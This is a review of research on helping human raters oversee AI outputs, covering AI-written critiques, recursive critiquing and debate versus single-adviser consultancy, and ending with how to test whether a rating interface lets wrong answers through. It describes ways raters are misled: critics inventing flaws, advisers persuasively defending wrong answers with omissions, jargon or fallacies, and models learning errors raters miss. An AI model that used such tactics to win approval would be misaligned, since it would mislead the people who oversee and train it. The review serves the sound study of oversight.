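AI-written critiques help people find more real flaws in summaries and programs, but it is less clear that they improve verdicts. In two OpenAI experiments where people chose the better of two answers, critiques made no clear difference to how often people chose correctly. Some critiques also describe flaws that don't exist, so a rater who believes every critique will approve fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

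### What a critique gives the rater to check

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A second model, CriticGPT, generated a comment that this was insecure because someone could give another folder a similar name. A rater can confirm this in seconds because the path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir", but the file is outside that folder.

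An AI-written critique points to a specific flaw, so the rater can check the claim and ignore it if it is false. If the AI gave only the verdict "wrong", the rater would have to find the fault or take the AI's word for it. Critiques only have this advantage if the rater has the time and knowledge to check them. If a critique claims that an obscure library handles errors badly, a hurried rater may have to decide whether to trust it without checking.

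CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't mentioned writing to them. Developers usually ask critic models for flaws, so the models tend to list at least one. Critiques could therefore make raters stricter without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Finding flaws in summaries

OpenAI first tested critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story was about a king who turned out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned the game.

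The researchers trained the critic model to imitate people, who wrote summaries and then critiques of the model's summaries. People also judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements as a "helpfulness score".

In the experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques, ranked by helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had planted a subtle flaw.

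People listed about 50% more flaws when they saw critiques. Most of the extra flaws were minor, often missing content, but people also found more serious ones. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used. The table shows results for the deliberately misleading summaries. The people who wrote those summaries judged whether each listed flaw was valid. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

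| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws listed per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The results on planted flaws are the strongest evidence in this experiment because the researchers knew those flaws were real. People found many more of them with critiques, but still missed more than half. They also made more complaints overall, and since the share of valid complaints hardly changed, they made more invalid ones too.

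Critiques also lowered people's average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and raised the share of summaries they found fault with from 54% to 78%. These summaries had no gold labels, so the changes could mean that people noticed more real flaws, became stricter, or both.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code, but trained their critic with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

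The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. They already knew about one real fault, so they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these comparisons and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critiques were better.

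### People alone, the critic alone, and both together

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed programs without AI help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on a typical program, and could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

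Other contractors received a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. The table compares the three arrangements on programs in which an earlier rater had found a real bug. Contractors judged the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
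| How fully the review covered serious problems | Least | More | About as much as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented or trivial problems | Fewest | Most | In between |
| How often contractors preferred it to a person's review | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

People working with CriticGPT found about as many serious problems as the model did alone, and made fewer false or petty complaints. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they probably caught few of the bugs it had missed. Asking reviewers to write down their own findings before they see the critique might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

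These results don't show how often raters would approve a wrong program, because the contractors wrote reviews and never had to accept or reject anything. Every program in both test sets also contained a known bug, so no one could wrongly reject a correct program. Earlier raters had caught all the naturally occurring bugs in the test set, so those bugs didn't include the ones raters miss, which matter most here.

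### Do better reviews lead to better verdicts?

McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring false approvals by having CriticGPT critique ChatGPT answers that a rater had already marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

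This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped the reviewers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were more likely to be faulty, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. The answers also had no gold labels, so invented flaws may have persuaded some reviewers. But the result suggests that a critic can help a project decide which approved answers to check again.

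In a separate experiment, the researchers checked people's verdicts against reference tests. They generated many solutions to difficult programming problems and paired one that passed every test with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution. They were given a critique of each solution but could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

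The study's only direct test of whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict found no clear benefit. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power, so a stronger one might do better. They had generated many solutions to find correct ones but only one critique per solution, using an early version of the critic.

Saunders and colleagues found something similar with summaries. Before their main experiment, they asked people to compare answers and measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to be due to chance. This measure may have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five people had missed, a rater who acted on it would have been marked wrong.

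The gains from human-written critiques suggest that the method can work if the critiques are good enough. The open questions are how good a model's critiques need to be and how many false complaints raters can tolerate.

### Catching more errors and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They built a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each program, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of:

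r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a number the developer sets. Increasing λ favours longer critiques. The standard setting produced about four comments per program.

The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for raters. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

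An invented example shows what is at stake. Take 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Without a critic, raters approve 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Two critics then comment on the answers that raters would have approved:

- A cautious critic identifies a real flaw in 5 of the 15 wrong answers and invents one in 5 of the 60 right answers.
- An eager critic identifies a real flaw in 10 of the wrong answers and invents one in 30 of the right answers.

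Suppose raters believe 80% of the real flaws that critiques point out and reject those answers. They believe only 20% of the invented flaws if they check the critiques carefully, but 80% if they don't.

| Critic | Do raters check? | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) | False approval rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 | 10 | 50% | 75% | 1.07 |
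| Cautious | Yes | 11 | 11 | 37% | 78% | 1.35 |
| Cautious | No | 11 | 14 | 37% | 75% | 1.18 |
| Eager | Yes | 7 | 16 | 23% | 77% | 1.47 |
| Eager | No | 7 | 34 | 23% | 59% | 0.76 |

Both critics help raters tell right answers from wrong ones if the raters check the critiques. The eager critic prevents four more false approvals than the cautious one but leads to five more wrongful rejections. A developer who cares mainly about false approvals might accept the extra rejections.

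If raters don't check, the eager critic leads them to reject almost half of the right answers, and they become worse at telling right from wrong than they were without help. But the false approval rate is 23% either way, so a team that measured only how many errors its raters caught would not notice the damage. It would also grow as models improved and gave more right answers, because any serious flaw a critic reports in a right answer must be imaginary.

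The example assumes that a critic never makes raters more lenient. But raters may trust an answer more when the critic finds nothing serious. If that led them to approve just four wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, the cautious critic would no longer reduce false approvals.

Some evidence suggests that false complaints and missed errors in critiques can both carry over into training. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote video captions, trained human reviewers critiqued them, and the model used the critiques to revise its captions. The researchers then trained models on the captions and critiques, and found that performance depended on how accurate, complete and constructive the critiques were. These were human critiques of captions, which are quite different from AI critiques of code.

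### When every rater sees the same critique

If a project shows all its raters the same critique, they may all make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into ratings, which might harm RLHF even if the critics removed some human biases. For example, the version of their own critic without the search for longer critiques learned to leave out many kinds of error that had been rare among the inserted bugs. Raters who relied on it would tend to miss those errors consistently, and a model could learn to make them.

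Showing raters the same critique could also make them agree more without making them more accurate. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to compare two critiques, the contractors agreed with each other more often if the program had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it. Those descriptions were accurate, so agreement was a good sign. But an equally convincing description of an imaginary bug might also make raters agree.

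In academic peer review, an early judgement can also anchor later ones. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that reviewers who write a critique should not turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject without an independent check. In a rating project, one person could check whether a reported flaw is real before anyone else uses it to judge the answer.

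### Are critiques of critiques easier to judge?

If a critique is too hard to check, it could be critiqued in turn. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, tested whether each further level of critique makes judging easier. Their 32 participants, all university graduates, worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams.

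At the first level, a person answered a question directly. At the second, a person read two such answers and wrote a critique that compared them and ended with the critic's own answer. At the third, a person read the two answers and two critiques, then gave a final answer. The arrows in the table show the change from one level to the next. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among five people who answered directly, which takes about as much work as one critique of critiques.

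| Task | Accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) | Vote of five direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% → 58% → 61% | 18.4 → 17.0 → 15.8 | 3.1 → 3.3 → 3.5 | 56% |
| Mathematics | 66% → 83% → 91% | 14.6 → 14.6 → 15.5 | 3.2 → 3.9 → 4.0 | 82% |
| Chinese reading | 72% → 79% → 84% | 17.8 → 13.9 → 10.3 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.1 | 80% |
| Puzzles with figures | 65% → 75% → 80% | 16.7 → 16.0 → 15.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 → 4.3 | 78% |
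| Civil service exam | 70% → 84% → 86% | 16.3 → 15.5 → 12.6 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.0 | 84% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every task, and the last person usually needed less time than someone answering directly. But that time includes only the last person's own work, not the time spent producing the four earlier contributions they read.

Most of the gain probably came from extra attempts at the question. The majority vote alone produced between 57% and 89% of the improvement from direct answers to critiques of critiques. The remaining advantage was 2 to 9 percentage points, or one to six questions out of 64. It was positive in all five tasks, and people at the third level also did better than a simple count of the answers in front of them would have done. The method may therefore add something, but far less than the raw accuracy figures suggest.

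The researchers then replaced the earlier contributors with AI models, which is closer to what a rating project would do. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and chose harder questions. The table shows people's accuracy as they saw more of the AI's work.

| Task and AI model | No AI | Two AI answers | Answers and two critiques | Answers, critiques and two critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
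| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English reading, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by a further 2 to 8 points, and adding another level of critique lowered it each time. If each figure covers 64 questions, as in the earlier experiment, the gains from critiques were one, two and five questions in the three rows. Chance could explain most of these changes.

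More material didn't necessarily make people more cautious either. In the English test, accuracy fell by 3 points at the last level, but average confidence rose slightly, from 3.77 to 3.80. Participants also answered the questions themselves, and each AI critique included its own answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pointing out a flaw from the effect of suggesting an answer.

### How well do AI reviewers judge now?

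AI code reviewers have improved considerably since CriticGPT. In a later post about the reviewer in its coding tool Codex, OpenAI describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can look through a whole project and run code. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than the earlier GPT-5 and made fewer false complaints. Developers can ask for only the most certain and critical problems or for as many findings as possible, but the longer lists still contain more false alarms.

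A critic that can run code could also support its complaints with failing tests, which should make invented bugs less persuasive. But OpenAI's account covers the quality of the comments, not whether they improved people's verdicts.

AI judges do much worse when the quality of an answer is hard to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had first scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only judgements that a researcher felt strongly about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5, which left 92 pairs.

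The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Because there were so few pairs, each result could be off by about 10 points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

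The result depends partly on which proposals the models compared. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well each proposal fits the question in such pairs. A model that does the same when writing critiques could lead raters to prefer an answer that follows the instructions closely but is based on a worse idea.

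The labels in this benchmark are expert opinions, not verified facts, so models that disagree with them aren't necessarily wrong. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone. The low scores also don't simply reflect a lack of research ability. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments for a fixed research problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Models that can design good experiments may still be poor judges of other people's proposals.

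AI models can also miss mistakes in work that is still in progress. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choosing the best next step for an AI agent. On engineering tasks, their average accuracy was 58.1% in ordinary cases but only 35.9% when they had to recognise a mistake before the agent did. The models were choosing steps rather than writing critiques for human raters, but a critic needs the same ability to notice mistakes. Until models are better at this, raters shouldn't treat a critique that finds nothing wrong as evidence that an answer is right.

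## Does showing the case for both answers protect raters?

Raters make fewer mistakes when they see the case for both answers than when they hear from a single adviser who is often wrong. The benefit is much less clear in other comparisons. Arguments for both answers didn't help when raters could read the source themselves. When the AI was usually right, raters who saw both arguments did no better than the AI alone.

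### One adviser, two arguments or a debate

In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer to a question. For the earlier question of how many moons Mars has, the adviser might argue for "three". The rater can usually question the adviser before choosing between "two" and "three". Researchers normally make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to ordinary use of AI, in which a person sees one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. An "open" consultancy is even closer to ordinary use, because the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

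A project can instead show raters two arguments side by side, one for each answer. In a debate, the two advisers reply to each other over several turns. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their raters. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. An adviser who argues that Mars has three moons can cite a real survey of Mars and leave out its total. A rater who knows little astronomy may not think to ask for the total, but a rival adviser could quote the line that lists only Phobos and Deimos.

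A rebuttal helps only if the rater recognises that it is right, and a skilled writer may make a false case sound as good as a true one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI-written debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = 0.002).

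Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than the study found, because the researchers kept only speeches that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also gave the techniques to only one debater at a time. If both debaters used them, the effects might cancel out.

In nearly all of the experiments below, one of two answers was right, so every rater who made a mistake in a debate approved a wrong answer. With a single adviser, the closest equivalent to the false approval rate is how often raters side with an adviser who is wrong. These experiments don't show what happens in a debate when both answers are wrong.

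### Debates about short stories

The early experiments, like Wen and colleagues' reading task, used passages and questions from QuALITY. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and pick supporting quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever they persuaded someone.

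The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each passage. The workers saw the passage alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the passage alone.

The opposing arguments did not respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same team, added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen raters up to five minutes per judgement. Raters could also abstain, which the pay scheme at first made worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows the raters' final judgements.

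| Shown with the passage | Abstain if under | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either scheme. When the scheme encouraged raters to abstain, they gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

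In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had raters answer questions about a story without reading it. The advisers, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the story and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Raters chose the right answer in 84% of debates, where two advisers argued for opposing answers, and 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser argued for one answer (p = 0.04). When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, raters believed it 40% of the time.

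In a consultancy, the adviser has no opponent and can leave out the evidence that would expose a false answer. In 52% of the consultancies where the rater chose wrongly, the rater had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, 46% of mistakes arose because the honest debater had overlooked good evidence. Raters also stopped too early in a third of the mistaken debates, either after one round or just after changing their minds. The researchers introduced consultancies several months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time, which weakens the comparison.

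When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, raters were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at misleading raters, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued alone for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find an advantage for debate with AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each speech, and kept the one a model judged most persuasive. Again, only the advisers could read the story. The 21 raters were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Raters were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

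### Why did debate help in some experiments and not others?

| Experiment | Could raters read the story? | Arguments | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | For 90 seconds | By people, with no replies | Passage and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | For up to five minutes | By people, with one round of replies | Passage and quotations | No gain |
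| Michael and colleagues | No | By people, for as many rounds as the rater wanted | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | No | By GPT-4 Turbo, over three rounds | One adviser, wrong half the time | 88% against 78% |

The number of turns probably isn't the main reason, since a round of counter-arguments didn't help when raters could read the passage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares the formats more directly, though with an AI judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two arguments that didn't respond to each other, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement came from seeing a second case, and replies added a little more on the harder questions.

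Access to the text is a more likely explanation. A rater who can read the passage can check a claim directly, so an argument adds less. A rater who can't read it knows only what the advisers reveal, and a second adviser with the opposite goal will reveal different things. This may also be why seeing two opposing outputs neither helped nor hurt raters in the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues, since those raters could search the web.

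Much of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. In a survey of 16 of the raters in Khan and colleagues' study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. An AI judge in the same study was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The researchers warn that without verified quotations, a debater could defend a wrong answer by inventing a different story, and a rater who couldn't see the original couldn't tell.

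### Does debate still work when the advisers are more persuasive?

An interface that works with today's answers could fail once training makes false answers more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges and advisers of varying skill. The judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but they became more accurate as opposing debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more.

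The results for people are similar. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisers raised accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. Khan and colleagues also found that people judged debates less accurately when weaker models wrote the speeches.

These results may depend on the debaters being bad at lying. The models in the study by Khan and colleagues had been trained with RLHF, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The honest side might not have the same advantage against a model that had learned to deceive.

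### Newer trials on health and science

More recent experiments replaced stories with real questions, on which people already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones, and then gave a final verdict. The advisers had reference sources to cite.

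Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. The difference in final accuracy between the two methods was statistically significant overall and among people with mainstream views (71.1% with debate against 55.9% with consultancy). Among sceptics it was smaller (69.0% against 64.3%) and could be due to chance.

Debate helped mainly by making people less likely to give up right answers. People who began with the right verdict abandoned it 27–41% of the time in consultancies, depending on how confident they had been, and 12–20% of the time in debates. People who began with the wrong verdict corrected it about equally often in both formats.

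Debate also improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average of the (p − y)² penalty described earlier. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so those who heard from a single adviser would have scored better by always saying 50%.

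*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave the debaters no hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions on little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

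This support is weaker than it appears. The people who saw debates happened to start below 50%, so their accuracy would have tended to rise even if they had guessed again at random. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and if that many people guessed, there would be more than a one in ten chance of their accuracy being at least as far from 50% as 57.6% is. The final gap between debate and consultancy, about 9 points, could also be due to chance. The researchers say the benefit carries over to related questions, but their test gives no evidence for this (p = 1.0).

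Combining people's verdicts in a weighted vote after the debate had a stronger effect, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

These trials compared debate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, which makes relying on one adviser look worse than it would with most current models. The results can be recalculated for a more accurate adviser. In the table, the split for Rahman and colleagues comes from their session counts. The 88% for Michael and colleagues assumes that exactly half of their advisers defended the right answer.

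| | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right after a debate | 84% | 70% |
| Raters right with one adviser who was right | 88% | 84% |
| Raters right with one adviser who was wrong | 60% | 37% |
| How often the adviser must be right to match debate | 86% | 70% |

Raters would be more accurate on average with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more often than the last row shows, but they would still approve far more of its wrong answers. In the COVID-19 trial, people sided with a wrong adviser 63% of the time but chose the wrong verdict after only 30% of debates. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. They would probably trust it more, which would raise average accuracy further but make its mistakes harder to catch. Jain and colleagues' results for evidence and verdicts showed the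 same trade-off between average accuracy and missed errors.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the effect of showing people arguments for both answers, using a model that was right on 75% of the questions. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone then questioned the model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked and answered again.

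People scored 71% with the model's help, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answer every time. Those who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. If accuracy on the latter was unchanged, the 4-point overall gain would amount to about 16 points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong. This is the most relevant result for false approvals, but it needs a planned replication.

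Even so, people missed most of the model's errors. Each person faced one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 reached the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had picked the wrong one when researchers tested it beforehand. In most of the rest, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several questions. A model that contradicted itself less would give them fewer chances to do this.

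Seeing both arguments also made people more cautious about the model's answer. Someone who started at 50% would typically end about 74% sure of it, compared with 83% otherwise. The researchers did not find that this caution was greater when the model was wrong.

The extra caution made calibration worse. The Brier score was 0.376 for people who saw both arguments and 0.329 for those who didn't (p = 0.006). (The researchers seem to have used a version of the score with twice the usual range, so these figures aren't comparable with those from the COVID-19 trial.) Recchia and colleagues explain that both groups were about equally accurate, but people who didn't see the arguments trusted the model more, and it was right three quarters of the time. With a less reliable model, the same trust would have hurt their calibration. A good calibration score can therefore come from habitually deferring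 to a model that is usually right.

### Checking an answer can make people surer of it

The second study by Recchia and colleagues did not use opposing arguments, but it shows what can happen when raters see one answer and then look for evidence. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each. For each question, they first estimated the chance that each option was right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

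Researching the question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant wrote that nothing they found had specifically disputed a wrong answer, so they concluded that the AI must be right. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not remove the effect.

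The guiding questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote about its own mistakes would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI output were also right 73% of the time. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but two of its members did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

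Confirmation bias may also affect how researchers should interpret earlier successes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that people had cross-examined the model effectively. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations about general-knowledge questions for a shorter version of their paper, also called *Confirmation Bias*. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

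Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody caught a mistake by questioning the model, and its advantage would shrink as models came to know everything their raters knew. The evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern did not appear on the study's reading questions, where people had too little time to read the stories and so could seldom know the answer already.

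Opposing arguments might work better if raters don't know which answer the model prefers. Raters in the debate experiments didn't know, because the researchers assigned the sides. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people could press a button to see the model's answer. A rating project could show both cases and reveal the model's choice only after recording the rater's verdict. None of these experiments compared that design with one that reveals the model's choice from the start.

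## How can a team test whether its own interface lets wrong answers through?

A team can randomly assign raters to different interfaces, have them judge the same answers, and compare how many wrong answers each group approves. To reliably detect a fall in the share approved from 40% to 30%, the team needs roughly 700 judgements of wrong answers per interface. A harder test measures false approvals again after the team has trained a model or selected answers to win approval through each interface. Researchers have tried versions of this test, mostly with AI judges.

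### Setting up the trial

The team first collects answers from the model its raters will judge and gets gold labels from experts who have no time limit. Some of the wrong answers should have already persuaded someone, because raters would catch obvious mistakes even with a bad interface.

If the team finds all of these persuasive answers by testing raters on the current interface, the trial will be biased against that interface, because it will include the errors raters miss with the current interface but not the ones they miss with the new one. The team can avoid this by running a pilot in which half the raters use each interface. The trial should also include wrong answers picked at random, with their results reported separately, since raters will probably approve hand-picked errors more often than everyday ones.

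Each rater should use only one interface, because habits from one can carry over to the other. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked against a clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. The two groups of raters should see the same answers in random order, with the same pay and instructions. Before the trial, the team should decide whether "I'm not sure" counts as approval.

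The team should report false approvals and wrongful rejections separately. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2024), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out that a change can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of an AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

The team should also report the time per answer. If the new interface takes twice as long, the fair comparison is with the old interface using two raters per answer.

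### How many ratings does it take?

A standard formula gives the number of judgements of wrong answers that each interface needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false approval rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 40% to 30%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, each group has to make about 1,412 ratings to get 353 ratings of wrong answers.

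This assumes that every judgement is independent, but a lenient rater will approve many wrong answers and a strict one few. The design effect corrects for this:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong answers each rater judges, and ρ is the correlation between one rater's judgements. If each rater judges ten wrong answers and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9.

| Assumption | Judgements of wrong answers per interface | All ratings per interface |
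|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements | 353 | 1,412 |
| Ten wrong answers per rater, correlation 0.1 | 671 | About 2,700 |

The second row requires about 67 raters per interface, each judging 40 answers. At three minutes per answer, that is two hours per rater and about 135 hours per interface. Using more raters for less time each would reduce the total hours, because the design effect is only 1.2 when each rater sees three wrong answers. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 35%, takes about four times as many judgements.

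The same trial can detect only a fairly large increase in wrongful rejections. With the same correlation and 67 raters who each judge 30 right answers, it would reliably detect a rise from 15% to about 22%, but not a much smaller one. A non-significant result would not prove that the new interface does no harm, so the team should report the range of plausible values for the change.

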